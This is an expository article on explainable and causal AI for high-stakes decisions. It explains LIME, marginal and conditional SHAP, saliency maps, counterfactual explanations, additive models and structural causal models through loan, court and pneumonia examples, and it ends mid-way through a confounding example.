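# Causal and explainable AI in high-stakes decisions: what the methods deliver and what they do not

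## Opaque models in consequential decisions

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) covers methods for showing why an AI system produced a particular output. Causal AI covers related methods for estimating the effects of changing a system's inputs or something in the world. Both matter most where a model helps to decide who gets a loan, a diagnosis, a job interview or a benefit payment. Most such models are built by machine learning, in which a program fits the model to records of past cases instead of people writing the rules by hand.

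Suppose a woman who earns £30,000 a year asks a bank for a loan. The bank's model uses her income, debts, a record of credit card arrears and several dozen other details to estimate the risk that she will default. The estimate is above the bank's limit, so the bank refuses. At least four people now have reason to ask why, and they need different answers.

### Who needs an explanation, and for what

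Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* that a system is interpretable only to particular people, and they sorted the people around a model by role. In their loan example, these include the applicant, the bank's staff, the developers and the financial regulator. Earlier borrowers, whose records trained the model, also have a stake, mostly in their privacy.

The applicant wants to overturn the refusal or to do better next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish these aims. Recourse is guidance on how to obtain a different decision in future, while contestability requires information good enough to support a demand that the bank revoke its decision. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. For instance, a bank might tell her that she would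 have got the loan with an income of £45,000, an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). This gives her a target. But if the arrears on her file belong to another customer with a similar name, the statement about income is still true and does not reveal the mistake. Huang and Grote conclude more generally that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. They suggest letting people query the model a limited number of times with changes of their own choosing. The applicant could then enter her details as she knows them, with no arrears, and see whether the decision changes.

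A loan officer has to judge when to overrule the model, and knowing what it leaves out helps. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The score does not account for how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. Similarly, a loan officer who hears that an applicant has just signed a better-paid contract cannot tell how far to adjust the score without knowing what it already includes. A longer explanation may not help. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical credit officer who receives importance scores for 20 features, cannot make sense of them, and ignores a model that would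 have improved the bank's lending.

Developers want to know what to repair. Rudin worked on a model to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The large gains came from interpretable results, because these revealed problems in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated.

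An auditor examines a model for errors, discrimination or breaches of rules, either for its owner or as an outsider. Many countries forbid lenders to use gender in credit scoring, so an auditor may want to know whether a bank's model does. The bank has a motive to be selective about the explanations it gives. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that tells an applicant she would have succeeded with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, but withholds the equally true explanation that a man with her details would have succeeded. An auditor who sees only what the bank releases can therefore miss the breach.

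These needs also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear that applicants who understand the model well will game it. Rudin argues that a score that can be gamed was probably badly designed, since raising one's credit score ought to mean becoming more creditworthy. That is a fair demand on the designer, but it assumes that the model's inputs cause people to repay, and many do not.

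### Complexity and secrecy

A black-box model is one that people cannot follow from input to output. Rudin gives two reasons: the model may be too complicated, or it may be secret. A deep neural network is built from many layers of simple calculations, and even if a bank published every number inside one, readers would learn little about how it works. COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, is secret, but its documentation indicates that people could follow the calculation if the company disclosed it.

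The two need different remedies. A simple model that is kept secret needs only to be disclosed, not explained by another algorithm. Disclosure can also show that the secrecy protected little of value. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules that used only age, sex and the number of past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

There are two approaches to complexity. One is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough that its workings serve as the explanation. Rudin gives an example that predicts the risk of rearrest. It has five lines, each adding or subtracting a point for facts such as age at release or earlier arrests, and a table that turns the total into a percentage, so anyone who can add can check it. What counts as simple varies by field, and Rudin offers no general definition. The other approach is to keep the complicated model and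 add a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training. The explanation may be local, about one output for one case ("arrears added most to this applicant's risk"), or global, about the model's behaviour in general ("across all applicants, arrears count for more than income").

Researchers have long disagreed about whether the first approach reduces accuracy. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the American military's research agency, assumed an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. Rudin calls the necessary trade-off a myth. She finds that complicated and simple models usually perform about equally well on structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for something meaningful, and she had not encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. She grants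 that images are harder and that interpretable models take more expert time to build. But credit files are structured data, so a bank that chooses a black box for lending should justify that choice.

### Convincing reasons and true ones

A post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model, and its readers may have no way to notice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it.

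Suppose the bank writes that it refused the loan because of unstable employment. The applicant has changed jobs twice in two years, so the reason seems plausible, but the model has no input for employment. Martens and colleagues use this reason as their example of an unfaithful explanation. The applicant might stay in a job she wanted to leave, apply again a year later and be refused again. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. They suggest that this may be the worst case, because the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

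An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data she has seen. A second model that used race could reproduce most of the first model's predictions. The explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would then fit the outputs, even though the first model does not use race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple model containing race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. It is hard to determine whether COMPAS does, because the model is secret.

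People also cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful to how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that answers questions about a text and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence of faithfulness.

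Researchers therefore fall back on indirect tests, such as deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that, for current language models, each of these tests rests on its own assumptions and different tests may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg want the same tests applied to models whose makers call them interpretable. They cite attention, a component of neural networks that gives weights to the words of a text, as a cautionary case. Some researchers had treated those weights as a readable explanation until later work cast doubt on that interpretation.

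Jacovi and Goldberg call a perfectly faithful explanation a "unicorn", since any explanation shorter than the model loses information, and they propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. Rudin is stricter, arguing that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time can't be trusted because it is wrong in a tenth of cases. I expect the tolerable level of unfaithfulness to depend on the user. A developer who reads thousands of explanations to find a recurring fault can tolerate some false ones, but an applicant who receives a single explanation in a decision letter needs that one to be right.

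### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Suppose now that the explanation is faithful, so the model did rely on the arrears and the applicant would have fallen below the bank's limit without them. Anyone with access to the model can check this by deleting the arrears from the input and running it again. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) points out that this makes the causes of a computer system's decisions easier to establish than causes in nature.

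The check establishes a fact about the model, but clearing the arrears might not lower her risk of default. The arrears may be a symptom of irregular income. If she borrows from a relative to pay them off, her file improves, but her income remains irregular and she has one more debt. Martens and colleagues distinguish two questions, "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy", and report that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping them apart. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects examples of this confusion from published applied papers that misinterpret feature attributions, which give each input a number for its share in an output. Some papers treat that number as the amount by which the prediction would change if the input rose by one unit; others treat it as a measure of what matters in the underlying phenomenon.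 Both readings require strong further assumptions about how the data came about.

The confusion does the most damage when people use an explanation as advice. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, which is a change in the model's decision, from improvement, which is a change in the person's real situation. They call advice that brings only acceptance "fooling the predictor". Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts, which can raise a person's credit score without making them more able to repay.

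Such advice can also stop working. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for a programming job. The model favours people who have a master's degree and people who are active on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A degree course teaches skills, so it is a cause of being qualified. GitHub activity is mainly an effect of being qualified, and tools can fake it with automatic daily entries. Getting a degree or inflating GitHub activity would help a rejected candidate today. But if many candidates inflate their activity, it no longer indicates skill, and once the company retrains its model on the new data, people who followed the advice may be rejected again. König and colleagues therefore recommend only advice that changes the causes of being qualified.

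To give that kind of advice, a bank needs a causal model of borrowers that shows which entries in a credit file affect repayment. Even a faithful explanation of the predictive model cannot provide this. An applicant contesting a false record does not need a causal model of borrowers, and neither does an auditor checking whether gender changed the result. A developer often needs to understand both the predictive model and how the data arose, because recognizing a pattern in the data as a fault requires knowing what produced it.

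### From rule-based systems to the present dispute

People have wanted explanations from AI for about as long as it has given advice. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, included a substantial explanation component, and systems of that generation could list the steps of their inference because people had written the rules. According to DARPA's 2016 account, those systems proved expensive and brittle, and the learned models that replaced them were more effective but harder to explain. DARPA's four-year research programme established XAI as a named and funded field. In the same year, the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions; scholars still argue over whether it implies a right to an explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* offered a way to inform people without revealing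 the model's internal workings, and a year later Rudin urged developers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and build interpretable models. Researchers still disagree over which approach to take. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, would have experts verify outputs instead of using post hoc explanation to earn users' trust, though they accept its use in debugging. Martens and colleagues still call XAI vital, but warn that a poor explanation can do more harm than an unexplained prediction. Huang and Grote defend a modified form of counterfactual explanation.

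### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Much of this dispute is about questions that evidence can answer, but no single kind of evidence answers them all. A theorem can establish what an explanation could reveal to an auditor at any bank that meets the theorem's assumptions. Laboratory tests can check whether the reasons given for a model's output actually influenced it, including the reasons that language models write for their own outputs. Researchers can test causal methods by comparing their estimates with known effects, for instance from a randomised trial. Only experiments on people can show whether a loan officer decides better with an explanation than without one. Audits and deployments record what happened in actual hospitals and public offices, but the explanation's contribution is usually hard to isolate. Court rulings and credit rules determine what a lender must tell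 a refused applicant, but checking whether a particular letter describes the model correctly still requires testing the model.

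## How explanations of a model are computed

Most post hoc methods require only the ability to run the model. They alter an applicant's file, run the model on the altered version and record how the score changes. They differ in which alterations they make and how they turn the results into an explanation. Gradient methods also need access to the calculations inside the model. Below, f is the model, x is the case being explained and f(x) is the model's output for x.

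### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME assumes that even a very complicated model responds to small changes to a single input almost as a simple model would.

LIME first describes the case as a row of switches. For an email, each switch stands for a word that is present or absent. For a photograph, it stands for a patch of similar pixels that is either visible or greyed out. The program then makes thousands of altered copies by turning random switches off, and runs the model on every copy. Copies that resemble the original get more weight. Finally, the program fits a linear model to the outputs, which is a sum with one weight per switch, and those weights are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

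Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy and z′ is its row of switches. The squared term is the gap between the two models' outputs on that copy. The nearness weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), in which D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. In the 2016 version it simply forbids more than K non-zero weights, with K as large as a reader can handle.

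The procedure is slow but practical. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest, which averaged 1,000 decision trees, took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining an image network's prediction took about ten minutes per photograph.

LIME can show that a model makes correct predictions for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish internet posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

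Switching parts of an input on and off cannot reveal some of a model's behaviour. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", greying out patches will not show this, because the colour is everywhere. If the model curves sharply near the case being explained, no straight line will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. Defining "close" for a credit file is harder, because the word has no natural meaning there. Someone has to decide whether £5,000 of income is a small change, and changing the kernel width σ can change the explanation.

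### SHAP

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, starts from the gap between an applicant's score and the average score, and divides that gap among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the method of division from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out how players who earn a payout together should share it. Let the players join one at a time, credit each with the amount by which the payout rises on joining, and average over every possible order of arrival. For feature i among d features, this gives

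φᵢ = Σ w(S) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), with w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

The sum runs over every coalition S, which is any set of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The weight w(S) is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing a game's payout among its players meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the payout gets nothing, and a player's share in two combined games is the sum of its shares in each. Lundberg and Lee proved a similar uniqueness result for explanations that take the form of a sum, and much of SHAP's appeal comes from it. But the proof applies only after someone has defined v(S), the value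 assigned to each subset S of players or model inputs. A model built for 40 inputs will not run on three, so the software has to fill in the other 37.

Marginal SHAP fills them in with the values of applicants drawn at random from the whole population. Conditional SHAP draws only from applicants who match the case on the known features. Writing x(S) for the applicant's own values on the features in S and X for a random applicant, the two definitions are:

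- marginal: v(S) = E( f(x(S), X(rest)) )
- conditional: v(S) = E( f(X) | X(S) = x(S) )

E stands for the average. The literature also calls the marginal version "interventional".

### The arrears example

An example from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this choice matters. In lending terms, suppose a model sees two yes/no features, arrears and job loss, which always coincide, and half of all applicants have both. The model ignores job loss and gives a refusal score of 1 to people with arrears and 0 to everyone else. An applicant with both therefore scores 1.

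| Features known | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Arrears only | 1 | 1 |
| Job loss only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only in the third row, where job loss is the only known feature. Marginal SHAP fills in arrears from a random applicant. Half of all applicants have arrears, so the average score is 1/2. Conditional SHAP averages only over applicants who lost a job, all of whom have arrears, so the average score is 1.

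Two features can be added in two orders, and each feature's share is its average contribution over both. In the marginal version, adding arrears raises the value from 1/2 to 1 in either order, so their share is 1/2. Adding job loss never changes the value, so its share is 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature is added first raises the value from 1/2 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets a share of 1/4. In both versions, the shares add up to 1/2, the difference between her score and the average score.

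Marginal SHAP measures how far the model's use of an input moved the score, while conditional SHAP measures how far learning a fact about the applicant should move one's expectation of the score. Anyone who learns that she lost her job can be certain that the model will refuse her, even though the model does not use job loss. The value of 1/4 for job loss is therefore correct as a conditional SHAP value, but it would be wrong in a refusal letter that claims to state what the model relied on.

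### The dispute over the two versions

Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal version on causal grounds. They distinguish the applicant's real arrears from the arrears entry in the model's input. The entry causes the output, whatever caused the arrears themselves. Changing that entry by hand leaves the other entries as they were, so the missing ones should be drawn from their ordinary distribution, not from one adjusted to match. This doesn't require knowing how arrears and job loss affect each other in the world.

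*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) reaches the same conclusion and shows that the problem also affects features that are imperfectly correlated. In a linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is ρ, where only the second has a weight, β, conditional SHAP still credits the unused first feature with ρβx₁/2. When the correlation is 1 and the two values are equal, that is half of the credit, as in the arrears example. Rozenfeld traces this to a hidden assumption, since conditional SHAP gives the same result as averaging two calculations, one that assumes the first feature causes the second and one that assumes the reverse.

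But the marginal version runs the model on combinations of features that no real person has. Rozenfeld gives the example of someone under 16 with a driving licence. The marginal value of job loss in the table likewise depends on applicants who lost a job but have no arrears, although no such applicants exist. This does no harm when the model has a known formula, but when the model was learned from data, no real cases constrained its output for these combinations.

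A second model that scores job loss alone gives every existing applicant the same score as the first. Conditional SHAP cannot distinguish the two models and assigns 1/4 to arrears and 1/4 to job loss in both, while marginal SHAP assigns 0 to arrears and 1/2 to job loss in the second. An auditor may well care about the difference between the models, because if people began to lose their jobs without falling into arrears, one model would approve them and the other would not.

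Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose, and they tested each version where they expected it to do well. They first trained a logistic regression, a standard linear method for yes/no outcomes, to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and reset up to ten of them, one after another, to the population average. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear model a marginal SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, exactly the change the reset produces. The marginal ranking was therefore bound to do better, and Chen and colleagues explain the result in much the same way.

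The second, more informative test used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. It then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal SHAP. A researcher looking for candidates for the next experiment has good reason to spread credit over a correlated group, because the model's choice among its genes was partly luck. The paper also reports that the elastic net, a different linear method, does some of this spreading by itself, so part of the benefit can come from changing the model and keeping marginal SHAP.

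Conditional SHAP's spreading of credit among correlated features can help an auditor who suspects a proxy. Chen and colleagues used data from 25,535 Americans to train a model of five-year mortality, but left out body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index no credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. If the missing feature were gender, a positive conditional value would show that the score carries information about gender, but not that the model uses gender. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that checking correlations directly can also find such proxies.

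The marginal version seems the better default for an applicant or a lender's own staff, since their question is about the model. Any report of SHAP values should still name the version used, because the label "SHAP" does not identify it. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, then approximated them with marginal ones by assuming for simplicity that features are independent. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast version for tree-based models, use the marginal version by default. A third version, causal SHAP, uses a causal model of the world to fill in missing features and belongs with the causal methods in the next section.

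On real data, the choice between the two ways of filling in features can noticeably change how an explanation ranks them. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compared the two for a related attribution method, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement was 0.80 to 0.82 on insurance data but only 0.47 to 0.58 on California house prices, where latitude and longitude are strongly correlated. The paper recommends reporting both versions when features are strongly correlated.

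### The cost of computing SHAP

Every extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. Twenty features already give more than a million, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical for an arbitrary model. Lundberg and Lee's answer, KernelSHAP, works like LIME. It switches random sets of features off, runs the model and fits a weighted linear model. But it replaces LIME's nearness weights with

π(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|))

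where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight, because they show most clearly what one feature does alone or what its removal costs. With these weights and all coalitions included, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. TreeSHAP avoids sampling coalitions by using the structure of decision trees, and its running time grows with the number and size of the trees instead of doubling with each feature.

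Sampling makes the explanation partly random. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times on each of several fixed models of diabetes data, with 256 coalitions and 100 background cases per run. The top three features matched in 77% of pairwise comparisons between runs for the marginal version and 84% for a conditional one. So in nearly a quarter of the marginal comparisons, the same patient would have seen a different set of main reasons from the same model. Larger samples reduce this variation but require more runs of the model.

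### Gradients and saliency maps

A neural network for images can have hundreds of thousands of inputs, which makes switching them off one by one expensive. Its calculations are smooth enough, however, for a computer to work out how the output would respond to a tiny change in every input at once. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this into a picture called a saliency map. Let S(I) be the network's score for a class, say "dog", on an image I. Near a particular image I₀ the score is roughly linear:

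S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The vector w is the gradient, which has one number for each pixel and colour channel: the rate at which the score would change with that value. The saliency map shows the largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network, the same procedure used to adjust the network's weights during training.

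Saliency maps contain information about where objects are in an image. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a public competition, although they had not trained the network on object locations. Each entry was allowed five attempts per image, and theirs failed on all five for 46.4% of images. The winning entry, which was trained on object locations, failed on 29.9%.

A gradient can mislead because it describes only an infinitesimal change. Suppose a lender's risk score rises with each missed payment up to three and then stays level. For an applicant with six missed payments, the gradient is zero, even though missed payments may be the only reason for the refusal. Models made of decision trees have this problem everywhere, because their output changes in steps and is flat in between.

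Integrated gradients address this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a reference input x′ to the actual case:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The path from zero missed payments to six crosses the range where the score rises, so missed payments now receive a positive attribution. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output for the input x and for the reference x′. Someone has to choose that reference, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows with a short example how much the choice matters. Let f be the product of two features, both equal to 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, each feature gets 1/2. With (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both answers are correct, because each explains the difference from its own reference. For a medical scan, a common reference is an all-black image. Black areas of the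 scan then get an attribution of zero, even if their darkness revealed the disease.

Raw gradient maps tend to be speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Another variant, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network, where a coarse grid of detected patterns has replaced the pixels. It weights each pattern by its average gradient, adds the weighted patterns together and keeps only the positive values. The resulting heatmap highlights a region but is too coarse to show which details inside it mattered.

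### Counterfactual explanations

Attribution methods divide up a score. A counterfactual explanation, the kind that *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* proposed, instead names another input, as close as possible to the real one, for which the model gives a different output. In symbols, it is the x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = the desired output

where d is a distance between files. A program can find it by trial and error, or by following gradients if the model has them.

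The content of a counterfactual explanation depends mostly on the distance measure d. Suppose a bank gives one point for every £1,000 of income and five points for every year in the current job, and lends to anyone with 50 points. An applicant with £30,000 and one year has 35. She could reach 50 with £15,000 more income or three more years in her job. If the bank treats £10,000 as equal to four years, the longer employment is nearer (0.75 units against 1.5), and the bank will give that option in its letter to her. If it treats £10,000 as equal to one year, the higher income is nearer (1.5 against 3). The model and the applicant are the same in both cases. She would learn more from seeing both options, and a bank can easily list several counterfactuals.

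Correlated features cause the same problem here as in SHAP. In the arrears example, the nearest input with a different output has no arrears but still has the job loss, and no such applicant exists. A search limited to realistic applicants would change both arrears and job loss, which would suggest to the reader that job loss affected the output. For images, an unrestricted search often produces an adversarial example, in which a change too faint for people to notice flips the label. Such an example accurately describes the model's behavior but explains almost nothing to a doctor.

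Even a sensible counterfactual describes only a change of input, and recourse needs causal knowledge that the search does not use.

### Additive models that can be read directly

All of these procedures exist because the model itself is unreadable. An additive model avoids them by restricting what the model may compute. For a lender it has the form

log-odds of default = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

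Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a small table for a pair of features. Log-odds are a rescaled probability that can take any value, so the terms can be added freely. If every curve were a straight line and there were no pair terms, the model would be ordinary logistic regression.

The explainable boosting machine is the best-known modern version, and Amsterdam chose one to screen welfare applications. It learns by boosting, which adds many small decision trees, each correcting part of the error left by the earlier ones. Ordinary boosting lets a tree combine several features, which makes the model accurate but very hard to read. The explainable version allows each tree only one feature and cycles through the features thousands of times. All the trees for income, for example, then add up to a single curve. Afterwards the program looks for pairs of features with a strong joint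 effect that the curves missed, and adds a table for each of a limited number of pairs. The limit keeps the model readable, since 40 features form 780 pairs.

The explanation of an additive model's prediction is the sum written out. If the starting value is −1.5, and an applicant's arrears add 1.2, her income adds 0.5 and her short time in the job adds 0.3, the total is 0.5, which corresponds to a default risk of about 62%. A loan officer can check every step and look at the whole income curve, for instance to see whether it jumps at £25,000 for no good reason. Post hoc methods add little here. As Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, SHAP applied to an additive model returns the model's own components.

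A readable model does not necessarily show what causes an outcome. If arrears and job loss always coincide, the data cannot determine how to split their effect between two curves, so the training procedure splits it more or less arbitrarily. The curves show that split accurately, but they don't show which of the two makes people default. A model also stops being readable when it has too many terms. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can understand a prediction to which hundreds of features contribute, even if every weight is shown.

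### Rudin's argument and the accuracy dispute

Rudin's argument for interpretable models, first circulated in 2018 and published in a journal in 2019, has three steps. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere could fully replace it, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the person relying on it does not know where. Interpretable models usually do about as well as black boxes on structured data, so a bank or court need not accept that risk. Afroogh and colleagues build the first step into their definitions, under which a model was never a black box if a second model is completely faithful to it.

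The second step holds for LIME, which replaces the model with an approximation. It is less convincing for SHAP or counterfactuals. An exactly computed marginal SHAP value is a correct answer to a narrow question, and a counterfactual such as "with £45,000 you would have got the loan" is either true of the model or not. These explanations are incomplete rather than wrong, but readers may think they explain more than they do. Günther and colleagues prove that for sufficiently complex models, such explanations can leave a reader knowing almost nothing more about the model.

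An additive model with pairwise terms can be expected to lose little accuracy on tabular data compared with a black box, because it misses only the joint effects of three or more features and those of the pairs it left out. Where these effects are weak, the black box's extra flexibility adds little accuracy. But their strength varies by dataset, and Rudin's comparisons do not cover every tabular dataset.

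Shortening a model's list of inputs to make it easier to read can also reduce accuracy. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used both an explainable boosting machine and XGBoost, a popular black-box model made of boosted trees. To get a shorter and less repetitive list, it took the 25 features that SHAP ranked highest and dropped the lower-ranked member of correlated pairs until 20 remained. It kept all of the top ten, because removing even one of them often made the predictions worse. How much accuracy a lender loses therefore depends partly on how short a list its readers need.

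Accuracy on past records is also an imperfect measure of a model. Ribeiro and colleagues compared their classifier of religious posts with a version trained after people had removed many of the meaningless words. The original was more accurate on held-out posts from the same source (94.0% to 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages collected separately (57.3% to 69.0%). A lender that tests models only on past records could likewise pick the worse one. The result supports Rudin's view that being able to see what a model relies on can improve it, but it also complicates her conclusion, because a post hoc explanation revealed the meaningless words.

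A bank with credit records can train both kinds of model and compare their accuracy, including on records from a later year. The gap will often be small, and then Rudin's conclusion seems right to me for lending. If it is large, someone has to weigh the readable model's extra wrong decisions against the benefit of being able to read it, and Rudin's argument alone is not enough to settle how.

An additive model is hard to interpret on images because its inputs, the individual pixels, have no fixed meaning. A curve showing how the prediction changes with one pixel's brightness would be meaningless, because a tumour can lie anywhere in a scan. The problem is milder for text, where a model that adds up word counts is readable, but such a model cannot distinguish "the borrower sued the bank" from "the bank sued the borrower". Networks that do better first turn pixels or words into long lists of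 numbers with no agreed meaning, and an additive model built on those numbers would be just as opaque.

A network can be designed to classify images by comparison. *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) applied such a design to breast masses in mammograms. The network learns typical image parts, called prototypes, and classifies a new mass by its resemblance to them, so a radiologist can view the matching parts side by side. Carloni found the approach effective and its explanations in line with a radiologist's view. However, an ordinary deep network still computes the similarity, so the radiologist can see that two patches matched but not whether they matched because of the tissue or the scanner.

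## What causal methods add and what they must assume

A model can be fully readable and accurate on past records but still be dangerous as a guide to action. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a program that learned readable rules from the same records produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death.

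Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors knew they were at high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule that asthma lowers risk to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their death rate low. The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could inspect it for other such patterns. Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on the pneumonia records, in which the asthma effect appeared as a separate term that doctors could correct by hand.

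The explanation "Asthma lowered this patient's predicted risk" was faithful to the model, but it left out a fact about hospitals that doctors happened to know. Causal methods require people to write down such facts in a form that a program can use in its calculations.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

The usual form is a structural causal model. It has one equation for each variable, stating how the variable's direct causes and some unmeasured influences produce it, and a probability distribution for the unmeasured influences. For the pneumonia patients, two equations are enough:

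care := g(asthma, U₁)
death := h(asthma, care, U₂)

U₁ and U₂ stand for everything unmeasured, such as a shortage of beds or a patient's general strength. The sign := gives the equation a direction, because asthma affects care and not the other way around. The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect, so it shows what affects what but not by how much.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed this framework, distinguishes three levels of question:

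- Observation: how often do pneumonia patients with asthma die?
- Intervention: how often would they die if hospitals sent them all home?
- Counterfactual: this patient had asthma and survived in intensive care. Would she have survived at home?

We can answer the first question directly from records. An intervention, written do(care = home), replaces the equation for care with a fixed value and leaves the equation for death unchanged. A counterfactual must also preserve what was particular to one patient, and we calculate it in three steps. Abduction infers the unmeasured influences on her from what happened to her, action replaces the equation for care, and prediction reruns the equations with those influences held fixed.

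The hospital needed an answer at the second level, but its model worked only at the first. Knowing the causal graph would not have been enough. If nearly every asthma patient went to intensive care, the records contain almost nobody with asthma who stayed at home, and no calculation can make up for the missing cases.

Another difficulty is a confounder, a common cause of two variables. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers have irregular incomes, and that 80% of them fall into arrears and 40% default. Of the borrowers with regular incomes, 20% fall into arrears and 10% default. Within each group, borrowers with and without arrears default at the same rate. Across all borrowers, however, 34% of those with arrears default, against 16% of those without. Clearing everyone's arrears would still prevent no defaults, because arrears have no effect on repayment in this example.

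The bank can find this out if it has recorded whether incomes are regular. It compares borrowers within each income group and averages over the groups:

P(default | do(arrears)) = Σ P(default | arrears, z) · P(z)

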